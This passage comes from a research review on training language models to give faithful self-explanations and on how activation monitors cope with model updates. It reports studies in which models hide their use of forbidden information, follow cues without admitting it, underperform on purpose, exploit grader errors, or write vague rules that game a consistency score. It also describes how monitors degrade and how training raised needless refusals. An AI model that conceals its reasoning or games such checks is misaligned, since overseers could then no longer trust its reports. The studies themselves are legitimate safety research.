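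The adapter also worked on models quite different from those it was trained on. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, a summary of the adapter's reports identified the missing refusals at least once, though the reports never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned dozens of habits for exploiting an automated grader's errors. Its answers revealed 16 of 52 with the adapter and two without it, but not the aim that connected them. For two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0% of the reports described something like this, as did 15.8% of the reports from comparable models that did not underperform.

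That last figure points to the method's main weakness. The adapter often reports habits the model doesn't have, as Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge. These habits usually come from the adapter's training set, and it reports them most when attached to the original model. The AuditBench score doesn't reflect this problem, because it counts one right guess in ten as a success and doesn't penalize the nine wrong ones. The adapter is also worse at reporting habits the original model already had when adapter training began. For two such habits, correct reports fell from 22–26% of responses to 8–10%.

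Even very small adapters work well. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports in a model with 14 billion weights. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the information is already available inside the model and that the adapter mainly helps the model report it. With adapters, accuracy on habits from familiar categories rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion, while models without an adapter stayed below 10%. But the researchers did not test whether a different model could learn to report the same habits from outside, and they do not claim that their adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

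### Translating activations for a frozen model

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, changed even less. Fine-tuning a copy of the target makes it slightly different from the target, so they kept the language model frozen in both roles and trained only a converter between them. The converter takes an activation from one run of the model and prepares it for insertion into a prompt that asks the same model what it means:

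inserted numbers = α × activation + b

α is a single number and b is a list as long as the activation, which makes 4,097 trainable numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. The training data were either features with existing labels or activations for prompts about known topics. Pepper and colleagues argue that this approach is the safest way to preserve any privileged access that exists, because the interpreter and the target are the same model.

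Each description was tested by having a model write texts that fit it and checking whether the feature became active. On the 70B version of Llama, texts written from the original labels activated the feature 50.0% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the untrained method, 66.8% for the simple converter and 69.7% for a slightly larger one. One feature's original label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", scored 2%. Without training, the model described the feature as a small hill or mound of earth, which scored 0%. With the converter, it described event listeners and callback functions in code, which scored 100%. On one set of features from the 8B model, however, the best converter only tied with the original labels when the test was to recognise texts that activate a feature.

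About 85% of the reduction in training loss came from b, which is the same for every activation. Even when the activation is all zeros, the converter leads the model to write a generic description in the right style. Much of what the converter learns is therefore how a description should sound, so a fluent description is not evidence that the activation contributed anything. A far more flexible converter with 16.8 million parameters did well on topics, but on features it largely memorised its training examples.

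Pepper and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps missing from a model's output. Asked for the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The researchers generated descriptions of the activations at every layer and word for 500 such questions. The missing name appeared at least once for 91.0% of the questions with the converter and 56.4% without it. Even on questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.26% of the converter's descriptions contained the name, so a reader who didn't already know it would have had to pick it out from many others. The model can also name the author of *The Republic*, so it might add Plato's name when describing an activation that encodes only the book.

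A fine-tuned explainer did about as well as the converters in the same tests. It identified 81.6% of topics, compared with 82.9% for the most flexible converter, and scored 62.3% on the features of the 8B model, compared with 59.2% for the simple converter. Pepper and colleagues accept that both methods can produce plausible descriptions with no basis in the activation. They argue that the simple converter has less room to learn such shortcuts because it applies the same 4,097 numbers to every activation, while fine-tuning can change millions of weights.

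## Explanation training while the model's behaviour changes

Removable adapters and frozen models do not change the target's own weights. Training the target itself to explain its answers is more direct, but it changes the model, and the labels describe how the model behaved before training. After training, an explanation can match its label exactly and still be wrong about the model that gives it.

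Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Introspective Coupling*, using hints like those in the experiments on copies of a target. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question when the prompt includes the hint "A", and B when it doesn't. The researchers record the label "without the hint, the answer would change to B". After training on thousands of such labels, the model answers B with or without the hint. The correct explanation is now that the answer would not change, but a model that has only memorised its labels will still give the old one.

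### A penalty for drifting

The researchers trained the target on explanations of its old behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour. With θ for the target's weights, the objective is:

choose θ to minimise: explanation loss on the old labels + λ × drift from the old model's answers

The drift term compares the probabilities that the new and old models give to each answer. It uses the same formula as the penalty that pulled the driving text generator's attention map towards the controller's. Here λ sets the weight on the old behaviour, not on the explanation. It was 1 in the main experiments and 0 in the comparison without the drift penalty.

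Guo and colleagues used two measures. Behavioural match is the share of questions on which the old and trained models give the same answer as each other, both with the hint and without it. Explanation match is the share of explanations that are exactly right, including the answer the model would switch to. They calculated explanation match twice, once against the old model's behaviour and once against the trained model's.

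In an invented example, the correct explanation is the same for the old and current behaviour on 84 of 100 questions, and the trained model gets 75 of those right. On the other 16, it describes its current behaviour 13 times and its old behaviour three times. Its explanations therefore match its current behaviour on 88% of all questions and its old behaviour on 78%. The 10-point difference comes entirely from those 16 questions.

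### Where old and new behaviour disagree

The main experiments trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of three tasks. In the first, the cue is a hint in a multiple-choice question. In the second, the cue is an instruction that frames a story in the first or third person, and the stories come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In the third, the cue describes the user's role, such as a teacher preparing health materials, and the model has to state whether removing it would change its decision to refuse a request. The last column covers only the test cases where the old and current behaviour require different explanations.

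| Task | Number of examples | Explanation fits current behaviour, not old |
|---|---|---|
| Hints in exam questions | 14,042 | 79% |
| Moral judgements | 24,966 | 82% |
| Refusals | 25,810 | 63% |

The training labels never described the new behaviour, so the model could not have copied these explanations from them. The original model also lacked this skill, getting only 14% to 18% of explanations right when the researchers gave it a few examples in its prompt. They call the effect introspective coupling, but do not claim that the model is aware of its own thinking or can access all of its computations.

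Without the penalty, the effect reversed, and explanations fit the old model better than the current one. On the hint task, the model's behaviour moved sharply away from the original within the first 1,000 training steps, almost entirely in the answers given with the hint. Behavioural match settled at about 54% during training, versus about 86% with the penalty.

The new behaviour might have been easier to explain than the original. To check, Guo and colleagues took a fresh copy of the original Qwen and trained it on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, the same score the trained model got when explaining the original. The trained model was better than the copy at explaining the trained model's behaviour. Its answers were accurate whether or not the hint mattered, so it was not repeating one standard explanation.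 The advantage in explaining current behaviour also appeared on the hint task in four other models, with 4 to 32 billion weights.

This result favours self-explanation more than the mixed comparisons with outside explainers do, but the model could achieve it without inspecting its own workings. If training teaches the model to work out what it would answer without the hint, any later change in its weights will change both that answer and the explanation.

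### Swapping activations to look for a shared computation

By swapping activations, Guo and colleagues looked for the tie between explanation and computation that Gomes and colleagues' survey took for granted. They paired questions that had the same hint but differed in whether removing it would change the answer. They then took the activations at one layer and one word position from the first question, inserted them into the second and measured the effect:

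shift = (score after the swap − second question's score) ÷ (first question's score − second question's score)

The score is the number the model uses to calculate an output's probability. A shift of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a shift of 1 means the second question now gets the first one's output. The researchers made each swap once while the model was answering and once while it was explaining, and compared the two shifts across all positions.

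The correlation was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the one trained without it and 0.20 in the original model. Any model might show some correlation because the answering and explaining prompts begin with the same text, but the correlation was low in the original model, so training probably created most of it. In the trained model, places that strongly affect the answer also tend to affect the explanation in the same direction.

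These swaps concern the answer given with the hint. The explanation also depends on the answer given without it, but the evidence for this is weaker. Swaps in one direction shifted both this answer and the explanation, while swaps in the other direction shifted only the answer. The largest shifts were about half as big as in the earlier swaps. Guo and colleagues cannot explain the asymmetry, though they note that this experiment is noisier because the swapped words differ between the two prompts.

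### How accurate the labels have to be

The penalty could be helping because it keeps the model close to its original behaviour, or because this closeness keeps the old labels roughly true of the current model. Varying λ could not separate the two explanations, because the effect appeared once λ reached about 0.005, where behavioural match also rose sharply.

Guo and colleagues therefore generated new labels at every training step. A chosen share of the labels described the model's current behaviour, and the rest were random wrong answers. When at least 70% of the labels were right, the model explained its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or below, it explained both poorly. Behavioural match with the original model stayed at around 50% throughout, so the difference came from how well the labels fit the current model rather than from its similarity to the original.

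The 70% threshold is not a general rule, because the researchers found it using a learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times as high as in the main experiments. At the usual rate, wrong labels did too little damage to reveal any threshold.

Training on labels that describe another model can also work. Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with ones that described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while still penalising drift from Qwen's behaviour. The correct explanation is the same for both models in only 53% of cases. Even when trained only on Llama's labels, Qwen gave explanations that fit its own current behaviour better than they fit Llama's or the original Qwen's. But the match between its explanations and its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%, so using Llama's labels avoided the work of collecting new ones but made the explanations considerably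 less accurate.

This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold, since 53% agreement is well below 70%. The lower learning rate is one possible reason. Another is that Llama's labels are not random. Llama also follows some hints and ignores others, so its labels can still teach the general task of comparing an answer given with a hint to one given without it.

### Behaviour learned during the same training

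Real models usually learn other things while they learn to explain themselves. Guo and colleagues tested this situation by also training a model to give designated answers to invented questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". The model could not have known these answers beforehand. The explanation labels covered only the ordinary exam questions.

The trained model correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5% of the invented questions it had trained on. It scored 79.8% on new invented questions, for which it had learned neither answers nor explanations. A model trained only on the ordinary questions predicted the first model's behaviour on invented questions no better than chance. The explanations therefore reflected something the first model had learned in the additional training.

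The second score needs careful interpretation. On new invented questions, the model has no knowledge to rely on, so it follows the hint. The hint matches the option it would have chosen anyway about a quarter of the time, so removing the hint changes the answer in about 75% of cases. A model could get this part of the explanation right that often by always saying its answer would change. To get the whole explanation right, it must also name the arbitrary option it would have chosen without the hint.

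The researchers also mixed explanation training with four ordinary sources of training text, including chatbot conversations, unusually warm replies and blunt refusals. Each mixture changed the model's behaviour, and each time its explanations fit the new behaviour better than the old. They suggest that explanation training could help developers notice side effects of other training, such as increased flattery, without collecting new labels. Developers would still have to ask about the right cue to notice a side effect this way.

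### Results that do not fit the account

In a comparison of learning rates, explanations were no more accurate for the model's current behaviour than for its original behaviour at the lowest rate. At higher rates the model drifted further and an advantage for current behaviour appeared and widened. Accuracy fell for both behaviours, but faster for the original. Guo and colleagues present the widening advantage as evidence against their own hypothesis, because it should have shrunk with drift if agreement between labels and current behaviour explained the whole effect. They suggest that larger steps may push the explanation to reuse the computation behind the answer.

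Most of the experiments adjusted all of the model's weights, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Training an adapter takes less, and the adapter's rank determines how complex a change it can make. Behaviour drifted at every rank the researchers tried, but the explanations fit the new behaviour better than the old only at rank 96 and above. Many adapters used in practice have far lower ranks, so a developer who uses one may get explanations that fit the old model at least as well as the new one.

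The tasks are also narrow. Each model learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of cue that the researchers had chosen in advance. "Would your answer change without this hint?" is much easier than "Why did you refuse?", where the cause could be anything in the prompt. The method also needs behaviour that varies. When the role description was removed, Qwen switched from compliance to refusal so rarely that the trained model never learned to predict this change.

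The penalty does not stop the drift either. In the experiments with Llama's labels, the trained model matched the original on only about 80% of the exam questions, so on about one question in five at least one of its two answers had changed. If a hospital used this training to get explanations from a model it had already tested, it would have a somewhat different model and would need to test again.

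Two models trained on both explanations and other text mostly kept their general abilities, with most benchmark scores changing by about two points or less. But the model trained to explain refusals scored about five points lower on school mathematics and 6.7 points lower on a test of truthfulness. The comparison does not separate the effect of the explanation labels from that of the other text.

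### Observers after their target has changed

An observer can go out of date when developers train its target further. It has learned to read the activations of one version of the target, and new training can change how the target represents the same information.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether linear probes, the simplest kind of observer, still work after a model is updated. Duan trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of model update, covering 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

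Storing the model's weights with less precision did little harm to the probes. Between 1% and 3% of them lost at least 0.05 in AUC, and none became unusable, which Duan defined as an AUC below 0.70. Fine-tuning with adapters did much more harm. Between 43% and 54% of probes lost at least 0.05, and about 14% became unusable. Probes for private information degraded most and those for refusals least.

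The information was usually still in the activations but had moved. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the old and new models on the same prompts, fits a conversion from the new activations to the old ones, and then applies the original probe. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the loss or brought the AUC back above 0.70. The method requires developers to keep the old model or its recorded activations.

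Refusal probes are sometimes less robust. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of roughly 8 to 10 points on Qwen2.5-3B after training on refusals, measured on the same test prompts as Duan's refusal probe. Describing each activation by its relation to a shared set of reference examples substantially reduced the loss. However, one version of this method reduced the loss in the 3-billion-weight model but increased it in a 7-billion-weight model.

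Observers that write descriptions can cope better with small changes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested observers whose descriptions must allow a second network to rebuild the activation. They applied these observers, without retraining, to 20 versions of each target model that had learned to hide a secret word. The table gives the average change in the share of the activations' variation that the rebuilt activations reproduce, where a share of 1 is perfect.

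| Target | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

The observers for the three smaller models remained usable. The score of Llama's observer dropped much more, and it dropped most on prompts about the secret word, where fine-tuning had changed the activations most. An auditor looking for the effects of new training would care most about these prompts. But Llama's observer had started with such a high score that it still performed about as well as Qwen's observer did on its original target.

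However, the original observer was no longer usable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been heavily retrained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. These scores measure how much of an activation a description preserves, not whether each claim in the description is true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues also report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a target in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), but say that they did not study it carefully.

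### When a new observer is worse than the old one

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that retraining an outdated observer on the updated target can backfire. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game with a hidden word, such as "moon", and asked different oracles to name the word from the activations.

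The differences between oracles were clearest when the models gave clues to the hidden word but avoided saying it. An oracle trained only on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. The differences were smaller, and all the oracles did worse, when the models had learned to refuse to discuss the word.

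The word was still detectable in the oracle's activations, so the information reached the oracle but did not appear in its answers. One likely reason is that a signal present in every training example does not help distinguish one answer from another, so training does not teach the oracle to mention it. Whatever the cause, an observer trained on the latest version of a model can miss the habit that makes that version different. Developers would benefit from keeping the old observer and comparing it with the new one.

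### What each design needs to stay current

The methods' computing needs are hard to compare because the methods differ in how much they explain. Most of Guo and colleagues' training runs took less than eight hours on at most two graphics processors, but each produced a model that explains one kind of cue. An oracle reads activations on many subjects. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), built for a model with 27 billion weights, was trained for 4,500 steps of 64 examples each. Training an observer to rebuild activations takes even more compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 processors.

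Developers can reuse old labels for built-in explanations, but they have to include explanation training whenever they change the model. Guo and colleagues always mixed explanation training with the other training, so their results don't show what happens if a company trains a model to explain itself and then fine-tunes it months later without explanation data. Reinforcement learning on faithfulness scores avoids old labels because it can score each explanation against the model's current behaviour.

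With an observer, developers can change the target model as they like, then check whether the observer needs updating. An outdated probe still produces scores, so nobody will notice the problem without testing it, but repairing it takes little work. An observer that writes text may need no repair after a small update to the target, though a large update may require a new observer. The adapter that Shenoy and colleagues built also works on fine-tuned versions of the target outside its training set, so training it once can serve several versions.

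The designs also differ in how easily developers can check that an explanation is still right. If a model explains the effect of a hint, they can run it with and without the hint and compare the results. If an observer describes activations, they can test how well the activations can be rebuilt from its descriptions. This test needs no labels, but it does not confirm individual claims. Checking an oracle requires questions with known answers, which are hardest to find for unnoticed changes from the new training.

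## Rewarding a model for accurate self-reports

Training on fixed labels gives a model explanations to copy. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the explanations the model writes itself, and the model learns to write the kind that scores well. If the score is based on approval, it rewards plausibility, so a self-driving car that stops because of rain would learn to say it stopped for a red light. A score based on counterfactual tests can reward faithfulness, to the extent that the tests measure it. Observer models can also be trained with a measured reward, based on how well a second network can reconstruct the activations from their descriptions.

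### What a judge of text rewards

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score responses. It receives the prompt and the response but cannot see how the target model arrived at its answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied what happens when the reward model also favors some ways of reaching an answer over others. They gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. The reward model gave correct answers high scores, but lower ones if the response said that the target had used the book.

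The researchers then sampled up to 16 responses per problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Part of the rise came from picking out correct answers. But when they replaced the solution with one for an unrelated problem, the selected responses were 15 points less accurate, so the model was still using the book, which its responses almost never acknowledged.

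In a second task, the model had to choose a pronoun for a worker such as a toolmaker without relying on stereotypes. Naming the occupation instead of writing "person" raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 7.6 points before selection and 20.9 points after. Acknowledgements rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. Training the model on the reward model's preferences had similar effects. Rewarding reasoning for looking good can therefore make it less informative about how the model reached its answer.

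As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues added to the reward model's input whether the answer changes when the forbidden information is replaced. This reduced misleading explanations in both tasks, but developers must know in advance which information the model might misuse.

Even a prompt can make explanations more plausible. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own answer would change. Asking them to identify the evidence first made the edits smaller and more like those a person would make, but less faithful to what changed the answer.

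### Naming a word only if it changed the answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the inserted-word test into a reward. They inserted either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question. The reward for the model's explanation is:

reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is true; otherwise 0

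The insertion had changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would receive an average reward of 0.5, no more than it would by guessing.

The model is given a prompt that already contains its answer and writes 16 explanations, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Only the words of the explanation enter the loss, so the reward does not directly encourage a different answer. If the whole response were rewarded, training could also favor answers that are easy to explain. Training on the explanations can still affect the answers, because the same weights produce both.

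Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples per run, which took about 60 hours on one graphics card. The scores below are correlations between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. The last column gives results on two datasets not used in training.

| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
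|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The reward clearly worked on familiar data. The paper's abstract highlights the 0.69 on new data, but the other three results on new data were weaker. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weaker still. The paper's text reports that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, and presents this as a sign that the model had learned an abstract rule about disclosure. But the results table gives 0.178 for the reverse, training on opinions and testing on random words. It gives 0.057 for training on random words and testing on opinions, hardly more than the untrained model's 0.038.

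The researchers also used supervised learning to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These models did this well on familiar data but still left the influential words out of their explanations. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, at least in models of this size.

One of the paper's examples shows that two explanations giving much the same reason can receive different rewards. Qwen must say whether a description of a human model posing as a soccer player implies that she is "smilingly doing a shoot". The word "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer from yes to maybe. Before training, Qwen explained that the second sentence introduced the idea of smiling, which the first did not mention. This explanation received no reward because the program that checks for mentions of "smilingly" did not count "smiling". A trained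 version of Qwen gave much the same reason but used the exact word, and it received the full reward.

In the other example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the word "tutorially" has been inserted into one of the options for what Remy will do next. The insertion led Llama to choose the option about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, Llama explained that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts Llama's answer, but it received the full reward because it mentions the inserted word.

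Trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to name an irrelevant word, but they give the reader less context. The models did not copy more of the prompt into their explanations, which would have been an obvious way to include the right word. Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether training made the models worse at the tasks.

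The method's labels also become outdated, because the researchers recorded which insertions changed the model's answer before training began and did not update these records as the model changed. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the old answers or the trained model's new ones.

### Reasoning that lets another model predict the answer

Checking for a word doesn't test whether the explanation makes sense. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) instead rewarded counterfactual simulatability. A second model, the simulator, is given the target model's reasoning and answer to the original question and predicts the target's answer to a changed version. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

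In the main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and the changed question leaves it out. The reasoning has to make clear when the cue changed the answer, and must not attribute the answer to the cue when it didn't. Training discourages the model from hiding the cue's influence, but not from following the cue.

Each round of training has four steps after the researchers have prepared the pairs of questions:

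- The target answers both questions, with its reasoning.
- The simulator predicts the second answer, once with the reasoning from the first question and once with only the answer.
- If the prediction with the reasoning is wrong, an untrained copy of the target rewrites the reasoning, for example by stating that the cue decided the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
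- The target trains on faithful reasoning as good examples and unfaithful reasoning as bad ones.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm stable, the loss for a pair of examples is:

loss = −R × log p(good reasoning and answer) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad reasoning and answer))

The weight R is set to 5 when reading the reasoning changes whether the simulator is right. Unlike Cheah and colleagues' loss, this one includes the answer. To keep the target's answers stable, the researchers also mix in many of the questions without cues, with the target's original responses to them.

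They measured success with a score that balances two kinds of error:

monitor score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, raised the simulator's detection rate for influenced answers from 12% to 87% on sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, with false alarms below 3%. That is a score of about 0.92. Scores rose by 31 to 48 points on the four main datasets. A simulator that saw only the answers hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning.

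After training, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning became much more frank. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and adds that they think it was not. The model reasoned that eating it was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its response to the user's view. In a physics question with a planted note marking the wrong option as correct, it reasoned that the note "seems wrong physically" but followed it anyway.

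Training usually changed task accuracy by only one or two points. On a set of science and engineering questions, accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1% after training on other science questions. Telling a model how the test works, without training it, helps much less. For Qwen3-235B, this was the best of four prompts and raised the self-report score by about 11 points, compared with about 36 for training.

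Rewriting was also more efficient than reinforcement learning alone, which depends on the model producing faithful reasoning by itself. The score reached 78% after two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten with reinforcement learning alone. On cues not in the training data, the score was 81% with rewriting and about 67% without it. Reinforcement learning alone also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed its length.

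### Where prediction falls short

The skill carried over to new datasets. A smaller model trained on general exam questions improved from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical ones. But the skill carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, its score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an option.

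Predictions also improved only slightly, by about two points, when another model wrote the changed questions freely, for instance by asking about a different entity or changing "most" to "least". On two of the four datasets, the simulator that saw only the answers improved too. The target's answers had become easier to predict without its reasoning becoming more informative, so a model can satisfy the reward by changing its behaviour instead of its explanation.

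Reasoning can help only when the simulator would otherwise predict wrongly, which mostly happens when the cue has changed the answer. If the weight R on these cases is too large, the target learns to follow cues more often as well as to admit following them. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models.

Another experiment helps explain the weak results on freely written questions. The researchers put the cue only in the changed question, so the target had to describe in advance how it would react to a cue it had not seen. The target guessed which cue to discuss, so the training seems to help less when a model cannot tell which factor its explanation should cover.

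### Fitting the rule to the behaviour, or the behaviour to the rule

Both previous methods treat changed behaviour as a side effect. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, made it an option. Their model describes in one conversation how it handles a type of request, and responds to a concrete request in another. A score measures whether the response fits the description, and training can use it to adjust either one:

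loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Training brings the model's self-descriptions and behavior into line by changing only the descriptions when λ is 0, only the behavior when λ is 1, and both at values in between.

They first tested the method on a task where reports could be scored exactly. A model learned to imitate the flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, and then had to state these probabilities. They scored its reports by R², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than always giving the average. Rewarding reports that fit the model's own flips raised R² from 0.24 to 0.64 on coins not used in the consistency training. Training on the true probabilities of the other coins gave 0.62, so the model's own flips were as useful here as the true probabilities.

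The second task used Llama-3.1-8B and sensitive requests, such as those that could lead to hate speech. The model had to state a rule for what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. No program can decide whether a response obeys such a rule, so copies of the same model acted as a jury, each judging from a different ethical standpoint. The jurors should agree only if the rule is precise.

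Another model, Gemini, tested the rules by using them to predict whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Llama's original rules were slightly misleading, with a score of −0.09 on the normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues used. Training the explanations raised the gain to 0.81. Training only the behaviour instead lowered the gain to −0.29, but cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%. Training both gave a gain of 0.66 and a success rate of 3.5%.

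Every version scored within about two points of the original model on general knowledge. Behaviour training raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1% to 10%, while the version that adjusted both behaviour and self-reports refused 7%. Each run took about 24 hours on a single processor, which is modest for a method that changes the whole model.

The examples make the gain of 0.81 look less impressive. In one, a user asks the model to pick out minority candidates from university applications who might struggle with "traditional values". The original model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help, so the jury gave it a consistency score of 0. After explanation training, the model still offered to help, but its score rose to 1 because its rule for such requests now prohibited only suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures.

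The new rule correctly implies that the model will comply, so it is more useful to a reader than the old one. But it does not mention discrimination or hint at why the model agreed. The same problem arose with requests about human control over AI, where the new rule listed instructions for hacking credit card systems as something the model would refuse. A model can probably earn a high score with any list of extreme acts that it would refuse anyway. The other main result may partly reflect this too, since extreme requests are easier to refuse. When Gemini wrote requests that Llama would refuse according to the rule, Llama refused 36% of them before explanation training and 92% afterwards.

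Pres and colleagues found that, without safeguards, the model reached an even emptier solution and reported that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. To counter this, they used the jury, fixed the structure of the rules, and added a penalty for needless refusals. The training data also have to include requests on both sides of a rule. Qwen3-8B refused so rarely that its rules about refusal went largely untested.

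Changing the behaviour to fit the description makes the description true. This is useful if the description is a safety rule that developers want the model to obey, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand the model as it was before the change. Pres and colleagues also warn that the change may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. A network that reads medical scans could lose accuracy if its most reliable patterns have no simple name.

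### From one style of explanation to another

If training teaches a model something general about its own decisions, the improvement should persist when the question is asked differently. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested this with supervised training in three styles of explanation: listing the most important word in a text, returning the text with that word blanked out, and replacing the word so that the model's own answer would change.

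To create the training examples, they blanked out each word in turn and measured its influence:

influence of a word = probability of the model's answer with the full text − probability with the word blanked out

The correct response in all three styles was based on the most influential word. An explanation passes the test if making the change it implies alters the model's answer.

They trained two sizes of Tulu 2, a chat version of Llama 2, on sentiment, relations between sentences and news topics. Faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. For the 13-billion-weight model on sentiment, it rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for listing, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking out and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing. Most explanations in the first two styles still failed, partly because the constructed training examples themselves passed only 30% to 44% of the time, as changing one word often isn't enough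 to alter an answer.

Training in one style also improved the others. For example, a model trained only to list an important word became better at blanking it out or replacing it. All three styles depend on finding the same word, so this transfer may show only that the model can use that word in different formats. Transfer to new tasks was more limited. Training a model to list words for sentiment raised its faithfulness by 7.2 points on sentence relations and 4.4 points on news topics, but the other two styles did not transfer reliably between tasks.

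In Doi and colleagues' results, the larger model's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on sentence relations and from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics after it was trained to list words. This appears to contradict their report of no significant drop in accuracy on the tasks. They mixed in ordinary chat data to prevent forgetting, but it does not seem to have been enough.

### Training on investigated behaviour

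In all of these experiments, the researchers decide in advance what kind of factor an explanation should mention. Karvonen and colleagues' data are broader because their automated investigator looks for the cause of whatever unexpected behaviour it finds. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars and produces both yes-or-no questions about the effects of prompt edits and a written account of the causes. The answers come from running the model again, so they do not depend on the investigator's opinion. The answer is "yes" if the edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change is at most 15 points.

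The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on its own investigations of itself, to rule out that the model was merely learning from a better one. Training on the yes-or-no questions improved both models on new investigations, including ones with prompts from a different source. Both also got better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although the training did not target hints. This is broader transfer than Hase and Potts found between their two kinds of changed questions.

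But training brought the models up to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, and not clearly above it. Opus 4.8 had no training on their behaviour and only read the same conversations.

The written accounts would be more useful than yes-or-no answers because they could name a cause that nobody had thought to ask about. Training on them gave mixed results. When the models were asked openly about their answers to questions with hints, the larger model's accuracy at telling whether the hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model's did not improve. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific predictions were often wrong.

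The difference between the two kinds of training data may explain part of this. Each yes-or-no answer is a measured fact about the model, while the written accounts are another model's interpretation of such facts. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these accounts to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. A model that learns to write similar accounts can copy their confident style without having the experimental evidence that supported them.

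## Observers that answer from the text or from their own knowledge

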